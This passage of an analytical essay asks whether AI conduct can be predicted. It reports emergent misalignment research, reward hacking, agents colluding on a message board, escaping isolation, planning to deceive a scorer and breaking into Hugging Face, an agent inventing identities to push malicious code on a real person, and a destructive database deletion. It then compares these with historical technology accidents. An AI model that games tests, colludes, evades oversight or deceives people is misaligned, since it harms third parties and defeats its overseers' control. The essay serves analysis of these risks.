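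The same approach would have failed in early 2024. Epoch AI found that the index had risen about 90% faster since April of that year than before, which implies an earlier rate of roughly 8 points a year. A forecaster who extended the older trend would have predicted only about half the progress that followed. The index also does not show which abilities will improve as it rises. Two models could have the same score even if one was better at mathematics and the other at finding flaws in software.

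*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) takes another approach to the variety of models by estimating roughly the best score that developers can reach with a given amount of training compute. This estimate may be more useful than an average to someone worried about a dangerous ability, because the most capable model matters more than the typical one.

Experts who forecast AI progress by judgement have mostly underestimated it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and forecasters with strong records, concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. These experts have a harder task than a developer using a scaling law, since they must also guess how much companies will spend and what new methods they will find. Forecasters can correct for a consistent error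 more easily than a random one, but only by assuming that the next error will be in the same direction. Faster progress on benchmarks also does not necessarily mean equally fast progress in ordinary work.

### Abilities that nobody has thought to test

How well developers can predict a new model's abilities depends largely on what they are trying to predict. They can predict the loss of a model trained by a familiar recipe very well, and its score on a broad index of abilities fairly well over a year or so if the trend holds. They can often predict the score on a particular test once smaller models have begun to improve on it. Forecasts are also possible for some tests that all the smaller models still fail, but the evidence for this so far comes mostly from predicting the results of models that already existed. Nobody can yet reliably predict the date or model size at which a particular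 ability will first appear.

All the methods for forecasting particular abilities start from a chosen task. A developer who fears that a new model will be able to break into servers can write a test for that and try to forecast the score. No comparable method forecasts what else the model will be able to do. Ganguli and colleagues point out that even after training, a model's creators may not know most of its abilities, because an ability can stay hidden until somebody supplies the right input. They found, for example, that language models became increasingly able to act as simple recommendation systems as they grew, although nobody had built them to do that.

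New ways of using a model can also raise its scores after a forecast is made. Wei and colleagues describe prompting a model to write out its intermediate steps before it answers. On maths word problems, this technique beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with at least about 10²³ operations. A forecast of those models' scores made before the technique existed would have been too low, even with a perfect scaling law.

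## Has the conduct of AI systems surprised the people who built them?

An untested ability does no harm while it stays unused. Since 2025, developers have gathered a good deal of evidence about how well they can predict a system's conduct, that is, whether it will use its abilities in ways nobody wants.

### Broad misconduct from narrow training

The best-known laboratory surprise is emergent misalignment, in which a model given extra training on a narrow task starts to behave badly in unrelated areas. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident, reported it in 2025 and later published the work in *Nature*. They fine-tuned language models on answers that contained insecure code and didn't mention the security holes. Some of the models then gave hostile or harmful replies to questions unrelated to code. In a control experiment, the requests for insecure code came with an innocent reason,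 such as a class on computer security, and the bad behaviour in other areas largely disappeared. The flawed code alone therefore can't have caused it, and the models had apparently learned something from seeing flaws that nobody had asked for.

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) presents a leading explanation. In this account, a model picks up many kinds of character, including villains, from the text it first learns to predict. Training on bad examples strengthens the internal features that represent the villains, and those features then influence its answers on other subjects too.

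Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, examined this account in four openly available models. They used sparse autoencoders, the tool that rewrites a network's activity as a list of features, to compare each model before and after the harmful training. Features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm had grown stronger, while those related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant had grown weaker. Adjusting individual features directly produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in well-behaved models and returned misaligned models almost to their original rates. The researchers also searched a million web documents of the kind used in early training for text linked to these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

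The adjustments are good evidence that the features help cause the misconduct, although 62% is the highest rate they reached, not a typical one. They don't show that anyone can predict the next case. To show that, a developer would have to take a previously unused set of training examples and state in advance how the finished model will behave. Vetter and colleagues worked backwards from misaligned models to the features and the text.

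Explanation has helped more with finding remedies than with prediction. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a related effect in a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks. This was a case of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a training or test measure without doing what the measure was meant to reward. The model also became misaligned more broadly. Telling it during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented the broader misalignment, though the model still cheated. Betley's control experiment had pointed towards this remedy, because an innocent reason had prevented broader misalignment there too. But it is easier to predict what will reduce a known effect than to predict an effect that nobody has seen.

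### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which each agent must use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of characters. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet, but hundreds of them worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share models and data.

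METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed account of how the agents behaved. Two staff members at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI published its own technical report the same day, in August.

The trouble started with tasks that no agent could complete. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the intended flaw. One agent concluded that its task was impossible, noticed that it could leave messages in a store of software packages that other agents were using, and posted a request for ideas there. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were posting in the store. Over five days about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined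 the attack.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. They could have submitted these flags at once and received full marks. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed a scorer would check their records to see how they had obtained the flag. (METR infers the agents' beliefs and motives from the reasoning they wrote as they worked.) OpenAI had not set up any such check, but the agents spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer they expected, and that search led to the attack.

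On 10 July an agent found working credentials for Hugging Face accounts that somebody had left exposed on the internet. The next day other agents got into the company's servers. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in a week later.

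Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers that would let them pass the test, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI's August report still describes an attempt to find the solutions online. METR thought that most of the agents were instead trying to find out how the scorer worked so that it wouldn't detect their cheating. It used AI tools to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main focus for around 60%, and solutions or records for roughly 30%.

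The two motives overlap a good deal, and METR didn't have time to check the classifications closely. It used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, as its tools, and could not rule out that they had misled it. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove confidential material from their report. They did not study how the behaviour had arisen in training, but they had about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and wrote. Most of these had small gaps, but METR estimates that together they covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. The agents' reasons are still partly in dispute, even though this is far more evidence than anyone usually has about a human conspiracy.

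It is much clearer that many of the agents recognised the attack as out of bounds. One noted this and then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back or objected. One decided the activity was malicious and stayed out of it, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. METR's search found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

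### The weeks before the attack

OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that keep trying for a very long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their own work. But OpenAI's own chronology suggests that the behaviour should have been less surprising by July.

- **8 May:** During training, an agent could not reach some files that it needed for a spreadsheet task. It tried to get internet access through the package store.
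- **12 and 13 May:** Another agent left a note in the store asking whether anyone had a missing file. Other agents found notes like this and began to add their own.
- **26 May:** Agents used the store to reach the internet. Around the same time, a team inside OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board.
- **26 and 27 June:** Agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator control of the store. An alert led staff to the message board, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
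- **4 to 7 July:** Heavy use by the agents put the store out of action. OpenAI made repairs, switched to a fresh copy and resumed its hacking tests.
- **8 July:** Agents set up a new message board.

Anyone who had all this information on 7 July could reasonably have predicted another message board. OpenAI says the significance of the earlier one was not apparent to the leaders responsible for responding to incidents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

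OpenAI found more evidence when it searched its training records after the attack. During one training run, the main model had increasingly probed its surroundings for forbidden routes. Serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents had also become more common. The model had earned rewards for some of this conduct, which made the conduct more likely to recur. In one task, the model had to recreate a hidden program by testing inputs and observing the outputs. It found a way to copy the original instead and received full credit.

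OpenAI could have had warning from these trends if somebody had looked for them earlier, but the company says it got better at finding this type of behaviour with hindsight. As with Chalmers's overloaded computer, the surprise depended on what each observer already knew. Some of OpenAI's staff had seen agents using a message board weeks before the attack.

### What a test of one agent would miss

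Lewis Hammond and colleagues had warned in a 2025 report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, that groups of AI agents can fail in ways that single agents don't, including by colluding. The Hugging Face attack shows how this can happen even when each agent rarely does anything unusual.

According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. These tasks accounted for 93% of those that the agents discussed on the message board. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 agents and spreads them evenly over the tasks. About 2,200 of them will have a task that no model has ever solved. Suppose also that each of these has only one chance in a thousand of setting up a message board. The chance that at least one of them will do so is:

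1 − 0.999²²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.89

A developer who tested 100 agents one at a time would probably never see it happen, but in the full run it would happen about nine times in ten. One agent is enough, because the others don't have to think of the idea themselves. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% quickly joined in. Tests of isolated agents could measure how often an agent starts a message board, but not how often one joins an attack that its peers have already begun.

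Together, the agents also achieved things that METR thinks a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even if it ran for a very long time. For example, an agent stops running when it submits its work, so it can't find out how the scorer handled the submission. On the message board, agents that had nearly used up their computing budget volunteered to submit early so that the others could learn from the result. Some agreed only after other agents pressured them. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all the assignments while it was active.

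This is hard to predict from the usual picture of reward hacking, in which a model will do anything to raise its own score, because many of these agents risked their own scores to help others. OpenAI thinks the habit spread from ordinary training, in which its models learn to divide up work through an official collaboration tool. When the tool was missing, they sometimes improvised. If that is right, the attack resembles emergent misalignment in that training in one setting changed the model's conduct in another.

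The group's effectiveness is easy to exaggerate. In the period METR studied, the agents never found a general way to get past the scorer they imagined. They also made confident but wrong predictions about when their computers would next restart. METR could not tell how much the coordination had helped the agents and how much it had distracted them.

### A measured rate and an ordinary accident

Incidents like the one at Hugging Face become known because they are dramatic, so they reveal little about how often agents misbehave. *Incident Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), is more useful because it includes the runs in which nothing went wrong. In July 2026 AISI tested seven models on a hacking challenge, in a total of 122 runs. It found 19 out-of-scope actions against real people or organisations, spread across 10 of the runs.

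That is a rate of about 8%. If the runs were independent, the true rate for the same mixture of models and conditions could plausibly be from 4% to 15%. They weren't fully independent, because one agent left public offers of cooperation along with accounts and materials that later agents found and used. The rate also varied widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in a combined 44 runs, but by the rule of three that is still compatible with a true rate of almost 7%.

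One Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions during a single long attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several online identities to persuade the person in charge to accept the code, but that person refused. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained and possibly deceptive behaviour against a real person without being told to. AISI found no evidence of actual harm.

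The 8% is not an estimate of how often agents do such things for customers. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full abilities. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. AISI can't yet say when the agent recognised that its targets were real and not part of a fictional test.

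AISI had reason to expect some cheating, since every frontier model it had recently tested for cheating had cheated, according to The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*. But AISI had not expected agents to use their internet access against real people, and it says it "did not anticipate" the extent and severity of their behaviour. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved.

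Jer Crane's company, PocketOS, lost its database in a more ordinary situation. Crane had asked for help with a routine fault in his website and wasn't running a hacking test. His case shows that an everyday request can cause a customer serious damage, but not how often this happens, because nobody has counted the similar requests that ended well. The loss wasn't a complete surprise. The standing rule against destructive actions suggests that somebody had foreseen this kind of accident and thought an instruction would prevent it.

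### Predicting a kind of behaviour and predicting an instance

In all these cases except perhaps emergent misalignment, somebody had predicted the general kind of behaviour but nobody had predicted the particular event:

| Case | What people had foreseen | What they had not foreseen |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | Training can have unwanted side effects | Flawed code could make a model hostile on unrelated subjects |
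| Hugging Face attack | Models cheat on tests, and agents may collude | The target, the scale and the agents' willingness to risk their own scores |
| AISI's tests | Models cheat and use means that nobody wants | A sustained attempt to deceive a real person |
| PocketOS | Agents sometimes issue destructive commands | A question about a website would lead to one |

Reward hacking has been documented for years. In 2016 OpenAI described a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by going round in circles to collect points without finishing the race. METR (2025) catalogued cases in which models cheated in its tests even though they wrote in their reasoning that users would not want this. The Decoder reports that METR later documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Carlsmith (2021) made the more general point that a system could do well on its developers' tests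 without having the aims they intended.

However, a prediction that models will cheat is so broad that it covers both a model copying an answer from a file it shouldn't have opened and 700 agents breaking into another company. Such a prediction is hard to get wrong, and developers can't use it to decide how much protection they need. Many people have also predicted many kinds of AI misconduct over the years. The predictions that came true are easy to remember, which makes the forecasters look more accurate than they were.

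A predicted rate can be useful even when individual cases can't be predicted. A fire insurer doesn't know which houses will burn down this year, but it can set premiums because it knows roughly how many will and how much they will cost. Neither OpenAI nor AISI appears to have had such figures beforehand. AISI now has a rate for one challenge under one set of conditions, and that rate will probably change with the next model.

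### Unpredictable systems or careless engineering?

Defenders of the "we don't know what they will do" argument can point out that even organisations familiar with the problem were surprised. OpenAI has studied reward hacking for a decade, and AISI exists to find dangerous behaviour before the public encounters it. Both knew that models cheat, yet both underestimated how far their agents would go, which suggests that knowing the kind of behaviour is not enough to be ready for it. The Hugging Face attack also supports the argument, because it depended on a mistaken belief about a scorer that the agents had picked up from a research paper and reinforced in conversation with one another. A team trying to list everything that might go wrong would be unlikely to think of that. Defenders can add that the explanation is still incomplete, since OpenAI's report and METR's describe the agents' main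 motive differently.

Critics see a series of ordinary engineering mistakes. OpenAI ran a test with many impossible tasks, let agents that it meant to isolate share a package store, and resumed the test after agents had taken control of that store. AISI left the internet open to its agents without software to monitor them as they worked. At PocketOS, a tool meant to investigate a fault was able to delete the company's production database. Competent engineers know how to correct all of these mistakes without understanding a neural network. In support of this view, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and software that surround them in ChatGPT. It also found that its automatic review system, which was not running during the test, would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.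 OpenAI was measuring its own safeguards after the event, but a hundredfold difference is too large to dismiss.

A critic can go further and argue that the agents behaved much as theory predicts. They had a goal, and when the permitted route was closed, they looked for another. Russell responded to the deleted database with this argument, which implies that the systems are predictable but that the behaviour it predicts is unwelcome. Someone who accepted this theory in June 2026 would have expected trouble from any test that gave persistent agents impossible tasks and a possible way out.

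Misconfiguration explains why the agents were able to go out of bounds better than it explains why they did. A bank that leaves its vault open has made a mistake, but it can still predict with fair confidence that most of its employees won't empty the vault. AISI found that the mistakes in its instructions did not fully account for what happened, because in some runs the agents went out of bounds even though they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. Such mistakes are also likely to continue. OpenAI says that the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that every problem has a legitimate solution, so a useful forecast of an agent's conduct has to cover what it will do when its task is broken.

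The critics are right that the record doesn't support the anything-goes claim, since nearly everything the agents did served a recognisable purpose. The record doesn't settle the failure-rate claim, because nobody has compared these incidents with failures in software that engineers fully understand, which also deletes databases. The assurance claim is stronger, because before July OpenAI and AISI could not have shown that their agents would leave other people's systems alone, and both were relying partly on the assumption that the agents would.

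Emergent misalignment is the hardest case for the critics. The researchers trained the model on examples they had chosen, and the training worked as they intended, but the model's behaviour also changed on subjects the examples didn't mention. The researchers had not left a password exposed or given the model an impossible task.

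## Have other poorly understood technologies been dangerous?

People have long made good use of things they did not understand, which is an obvious objection to the claim that poorly understood systems go wrong more often. Scherer (2017), in *On AI, Prescription Drugs, and Managing the Risks*, takes his examples from medicine. When Edward Jenner began vaccinating people against smallpox in the 1790s, nobody had yet discovered viruses, and the leading theory blamed the disease on bad-smelling fumes. Doctors still prescribe some antidepressants with only a hypothesis about how they work. Farmers likewise bred wheat, cattle and dogs for thousands of years before anyone knew what a gene was.

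These technologies mostly turned out well, so ignorance of the mechanism isn't enough to make a technology dangerous. They turned out well in large part because of testing. About nine in ten drugs tested in people never reach the market, mostly because they don't work or aren't safe. Unlike an experimental drug, an approved one is therefore fairly likely to be safe and effective, even if nobody understands how either works. Long use without systematic testing gives much less protection. Doctors bled their patients for some two thousand years, usually doing harm, and the practice declined only after nineteenth-century physicians began to count who recovered.

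### What the thalidomide tests missed

The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. Even very large doses didn't kill laboratory rodents, so the company promoted the drug as exceptionally safe. Grünenthal had not properly tested the drug's effects on unborn children. By the time the company withdrew it in November 1961, thalidomide had caused severe malformations, often missing or shortened limbs, in more than 10,000 babies.

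The United States largely escaped the harm from thalidomide because Frances Kelsey, who reviewed new drugs for the Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve it until the manufacturer supplied better evidence of its safety. She applied something like the assurance claim, that the maker must show a product is safe, and this protected people from malformations she had not predicted.

People can use a substance fairly safely if they know what harm it does, even if they don't know how. American regulators approved thalidomide for a complication of leprosy in 1998, when its mechanism was almost as obscure as in 1957. Researchers didn't identify the main protein it acts on until 2010. But by 1998 doctors knew which patients were at risk, and strict rules kept the drug away from pregnant women. Doctors had learned about the harm from the injured children, though, and knowing the mechanism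 might have let them foresee it.

### Castle Bravo

Physicists understood nuclear weapons far better than doctors understood thalidomide, but nuclear tests still produced dangerous surprises. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test called Castle Bravo. According to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), planners expected an explosion equivalent to 6 million tons of TNT (6 megatons). The actual yield was 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

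Nielsen (2026) gives the usual explanation in *Which Future?*. The fuel contained lithium-6, which the designers expected to turn into tritium, which releases energy when it fuses, and lithium-7, which they expected to do nothing. In the explosion, lithium-7 also produced tritium. According to Brookings, only 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, so the designers had treated most of the lithium as inert. The National Security Archive adds that the full reason for the miscalculation is still classified.

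*Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), an official history, disputes this account, in which one missing fact caused the disaster. The designers had calculated that the yield might conceivably reach 15 megatons, and they sent this upper limit to the scientists in charge about ten days before the test. One of those scientists, William Ogle, had already based the safe distance for aircraft on an even larger figure, which may have prevented immediate deaths. The extra yield made the contamination of inhabited islands worse, but Kunkle and Ristvet conclude that fallout would have reached them anyway, because a 7-megaton test later that spring produced a cloud of similar size.

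The more serious mistake concerned the fallout. Before the first test of this kind, Mike, in 1952, planners evacuated the nearest inhabited atoll because they had no idea how much fallout to expect. Surprisingly little came down. Partly for that reason, and partly because of budget cuts, they took less care in 1954 and decided not to evacuate the neighbouring atolls. Popular Mechanics' *How a U.S. Bomb Test Became a Nuclear Disaster* (2026) explains that the planners expected the debris to take 12 to 15 hours to reach inhabited islands, losing much of its radioactivity on the way. But Bravo exploded on a coral reef, and the pulverised coral formed heavy grains that fell within hours. About 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation.

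### A chain reaction that ran down

Many scientists had made a similar mistake in the early days of nuclear research. In 1940, amid fears that uranium experiments might blow up New York, *Scientific American* published *Don't Worry—It Can't Happen* (Harrington, 1940). Harrington described a French experiment in which splitting atoms released neutrons that split more atoms, but wrote that the reaction "runs down and stops like an unwound clock" instead of building up to an explosion.

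A simple model shows how much could change if the conditions did. Suppose that each generation of neutrons produces k times as many in the next. A reaction that starts with 100 neutrons then has this many after n generations:

100 × kⁿ

After 50 generations, less than one neutron is left on average if k is 0.9, but there are nearly 12,000 if k is 1.1. The French team had put their uranium in ordinary water, which slows neutrons, as the reaction requires, but also absorbs many of them. Graphite slows neutrons too and absorbs far fewer. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online companion to a book on AI risk, recounts how Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built a pile of uranium and 45,000 graphite blocks in 1942, and the reaction kept itself going.

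The French result was correct, and the team had warned that it might apply only to their own set-up, but according to Harrington, most scientists thought it was probably true in general. In *Don't Worry*, a commentary on the article, Anders Sandberg, who studies large-scale risks, argues that evidence of safety under known conditions extends to other cases only if the conditions can't change or the result can be smoothly extrapolated. Neither was true of uranium. He sees the same mistake in claims that AI will stay safe because it is too unreliable to improve itself or carry out a harmful plan, since developers are trying to make it more reliable. He also questions whether always making things up would stop AI systems from being dangerous, since people make things up too and can still be dangerous.

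Sandberg's argument shows only that a safe record may not carry over to new conditions. Uranium has an unusually sharp threshold at k = 1, while many technologies change gradually as people scale them up. Some nuclear fears proved groundless. Nielsen recounts that in 1946 physicists investigated whether a hydrogen bomb could ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and destroy almost all life on Earth, and they correctly concluded that it couldn't. No experiment could have settled that question safely. When a single failure would be catastrophic, people can't learn by trial and error, and only understanding the mechanism can provide assurance beforehand.

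### When ignorance is tolerable

Medicine and farming had several advantages that made ignorance of the mechanism less dangerous. AI systems share only some of them.

Jenner tested his vaccine on one boy before trying it more widely, and modern drug trials usually begin with a few dozen volunteers. AI developers can also start small, and can run far more trials than any drug company. But a drug trial rarely harms anyone outside it, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

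One patient's bad reaction to a drug doesn't cause one in anybody else. Patients also differ, so a dangerous drug may harm a few people before it can harm many. All copies of an AI model have the same weights, so a message that makes one copy misbehave will probably affect the others too. However, a company can switch off a model on its own servers much faster than a drug maker can recall its tablets, though it can't switch off copies that others have downloaded if it has published the weights.

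**Reversible harm.** In 1967 American breeders released the Lenape potato, which made excellent crisps but turned out to contain unusually high levels of a natural poison. They withdrew it in 1970. Nobody could withdraw the African honey bees that escaped from a breeding programme in Brazil in 1957, because they interbred with local bees and spread, reaching Texas in 1990. Some harm from AI can be reversed and some can't. Jer Crane's company recovered from the loss of its database in three days, but a company can't undo the theft of its data, and a model that copied itself onto other people's computers would be hard to withdraw, as the bees were.

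Aspirin tablets contain the same active molecule as they did a century ago, so doctors can keep learning from experience with them. An AI model with fixed weights is just as stable, but developers keep replacing their models, and customers keep giving them new tools and instructions. Much of what people learn about one model may not apply to its successor.

Thalidomide had the same effects whether or not anybody was studying it, but some AI models recognise tests and behave better in them. Bacteria do adapt, by evolving resistance to antibiotics, but they don't recognise clinical trials and act differently during them. The closest precedent is probably a new employee on probation, whose good conduct is only moderate evidence of how they will behave afterwards.

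Scherer concludes from the history of drugs that opaque AI systems need rigorous testing before they go on sale, and that people can then accept not understanding them. He believes drug trials would very probably expose any hidden danger. That confidence is harder to justify for an AI system that may recognise it is being tested. Researchers had not yet documented this problem in language models when he wrote.

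### Normal accidents

The dangers described so far came from ignorance of how something works. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied accidents in systems whose parts engineers understood well. In *Normal Accidents*, a piece in The Montreal Review, he recalls that he began in 1979, when somebody asked him to write about that year's accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. He decided that the accident had resulted from the plant's interactive complexity and tight coupling, two features that earlier research had neglected. He developed the idea in *Normal accident at three Mile Island* (1981) and then in a book, also called *Normal Accidents*.

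A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. AHRQ PSNet, an American government website on patient safety, describes such a system as one in which no single operator can immediately foresee the consequences of an action. A system is tightly coupled if it has little slack, so one event quickly leads to the next and operators can't pause to think. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a class can meet next week if the lecturer falls ill. Perrow argued that systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled will eventually have serious accidents whatever precautions people take.

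Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents* emphasises that he called such accidents normal because they follow from the structure of the system, not because they happen often. If a power plant has a one in 1,000 chance of a serious accident each year, it will probably close without ever having had one, but 400 such plants together will have one every two and a half years on average.

The events at Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979 show how small faults can combine:

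1. Workers were trying to clear a blocked filter in the non-nuclear part of the plant. The pumps that supplied water to carry heat away from the reactor system stopped.
2. Backup pumps started automatically, but somebody had left their valves closed after maintenance, so no water got through. A paper tag covered one of the lights that would have shown this.
3. Pressure rose in the reactor, and a relief valve opened to let steam out. The reactor shut down, but its fuel went on producing heat.
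4. The relief valve should have closed again within seconds. It stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it. A light on the control panel went out, so the operators thought the valve was shut, although the light showed only whether the valve had power to open.
5. A gauge showed a high water level in a tank connected to the reactor. The operators concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. In fact, steam forming in the reactor was pushing water into the tank.
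6. After more than two hours, staff closed another valve and stopped the leak. By then part of the core had been without water, and about half of it melted. The containment building kept in nearly all the radioactive material.

Engineers understood pumps, valves and indicator lights, and operators could have coped with a fault in any one of them, but the combination of faults misled the operators. A system with 1,000 parts has nearly 500,000 possible pairs of faults and about 166 million possible sets of three, so designers can't examine each one.

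An encyclopedia entry on Perrow's book, *Normal Accidents*, describes another accident. In 1980 an oil rig on Lake Peigneur in Louisiana drilled into a salt mine beneath it, and the lake drained in seven hours, though nobody died. The drillers presumably understood drilling and the miners understood mining, but neither group understood how their operations were related. Similarly, researchers might one day explain every part of an AI model and still not foresee what a thousand copies would do when connected to one another and to the internet. Perrow's cases don't show that it is safe to leave the parts unexplained, and developers don't currently fully understand either the model or the larger system around it.

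### Are such accidents inevitable?

Perrow's most controversial claim is that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, which applies his theory to aviation, objects that these two properties alone don't produce accidents. Three Mile Island had both even on days when nothing went wrong. Something must also trigger an accident, and better equipment or training might prevent that trigger.

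In the 1980s researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, began to study organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. These "high-reliability organisations" trained constantly, reported small errors before they became large ones and kept backups for important equipment and staff. On a carrier, even a junior sailor could stop a landing that looked unsafe. The researchers concluded that good organisation can keep accidents much rarer than Perrow's theory suggests.

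Perrow's reply to this kind of solution was that a complex system needs operators who can improvise when something unexpected happens, but a tightly coupled one needs strict central control, because one person's improvisation immediately affects everyone else. An organisation can't fully have both. A defender of Perrow can also say that an organisation with a good record hasn't had its accident yet. But they could say this after any number of safe years, which makes the claim that accidents are inevitable very hard to test.

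Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and her co-authors criticise both theories. They point out that high-reliability organisations mostly use technology that changes slowly, which gives them time to learn its hazards. Many can also stop and try again. A pilot who can't land on a carrier flies round for another attempt, so the operation is less tightly coupled than it looks. They also argue, against Perrow, that engineers can reduce complexity and coupling, or control their effects, instead of accepting them or abandoning the technology.

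They also distinguish reliability from safety, using the loss of the Mars Polar Lander in 1999 as an example. Investigators concluded that the spacecraft's legs had probably jolted as they unfolded, producing a signal that the software took for touchdown, so it shut off the engines while the craft was still about 40 metres up. The legs and the software had both worked as intended, so more reliable parts wouldn't have helped. Someone who had studied the whole landing sequence could have programmed the software to ignore the signal until the craft was nearly on the ground.

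Leveson therefore identifies the dangerous states of the whole system and designs controls that keep it out of them. This is encouraging for AI because it doesn't require a complete explanation of every part. But the controls have to cover whatever the parts might do, which is much easier to specify for a landing leg than for an agent that can write its own software. High-reliability organisations were also helped by technology that changed slowly, which AI companies don't have.

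### The flash crash

Automated systems interacted badly in the American stock market on 6 May 2010. That day an investment company set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are agreements tied to the future value of the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the computer program that did the selling was set to sell, every minute, 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

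Mother Jones (2010) quotes the official report by staff at the two federal market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. From 2:32 to 2:45 p.m., the program sold about 35,000 contracts. Investors reducing their holdings sold a net total of more than 80,000, while investors increasing theirs bought only about 50,000. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, began passing contracts rapidly to one another, which the regulators call a "hot-potato" effect. The price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

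This trading could make the selling program speed up. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If high-frequency traders then pass contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 30,000 a minute, the program sells 2,700, even though no new investor has appeared to buy them. Selling more only when trading is busy looks cautious in an ordinary market, but it becomes dangerous when other programs create the activity.

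At 2:45:28 the exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds, and their price then began to recover. The exchange rejected the idea that one seller was to blame, noting that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's trading. If the exchange was right, no single program was responsible, and examining the programs one at a time would have been even less likely to give a warning.

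Scherer knows of nobody who has claimed that the designers of the trading programs didn't understand them. He thinks nobody could have modelled how the programs would interact, but that risks of this kind are easier to manage than those of a technology that is itself poorly understood. The five-second pause partly supports him, because it worked before anyone had diagnosed the problem. The pause was possible because all the contracts traded on one exchange, which could halt everyone at once. There is no equivalent way to halt AI agents that operate across the internet, and developers understand each agent less well than traders understood their programs.

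### Choosing the cases

Anyone can make poorly understood technologies look safe or dangerous by choosing the right examples. Critics of the black-box argument can cite vaccines and ignore the many useless and harmful remedies people tried before them, while defenders can cite thalidomide and ignore the drugs that did what doctors hoped even though nobody fully understood them. Nielsen lists asbestos, the insecticide DDT, leaded petrol and ozone-damaging CFCs as products whose dangers people didn't understand well enough until it was too late. These are all disasters, so the list can't show how often poor understanding leads to one.

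Deciding which technologies belong on such a list is also difficult. People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and workers who made the petrol additive died of lead poisoning in the 1920s. Companies went on selling leaded petrol for decades, so the harm came at least partly from ignoring known dangers rather than from poor understanding. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb had detailed theories, a previous test and a calculated upper limit, and most people would probably have called the bomb well understood if its fallout had missed the islands. If researchers label a technology "poorly understood" because it caused an accident, poorly understood technologies will seem to cause more accidents.

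A fair comparison would record how well people understood each technology before anyone knew its effects, and would include technologies that caused no serious problems. Grace and colleagues cite no such comparison for their claim that poorly understood systems are more likely to have unwanted consequences. Scherer and Nielsen don't provide one either, so their examples don't settle whether the claim is true.

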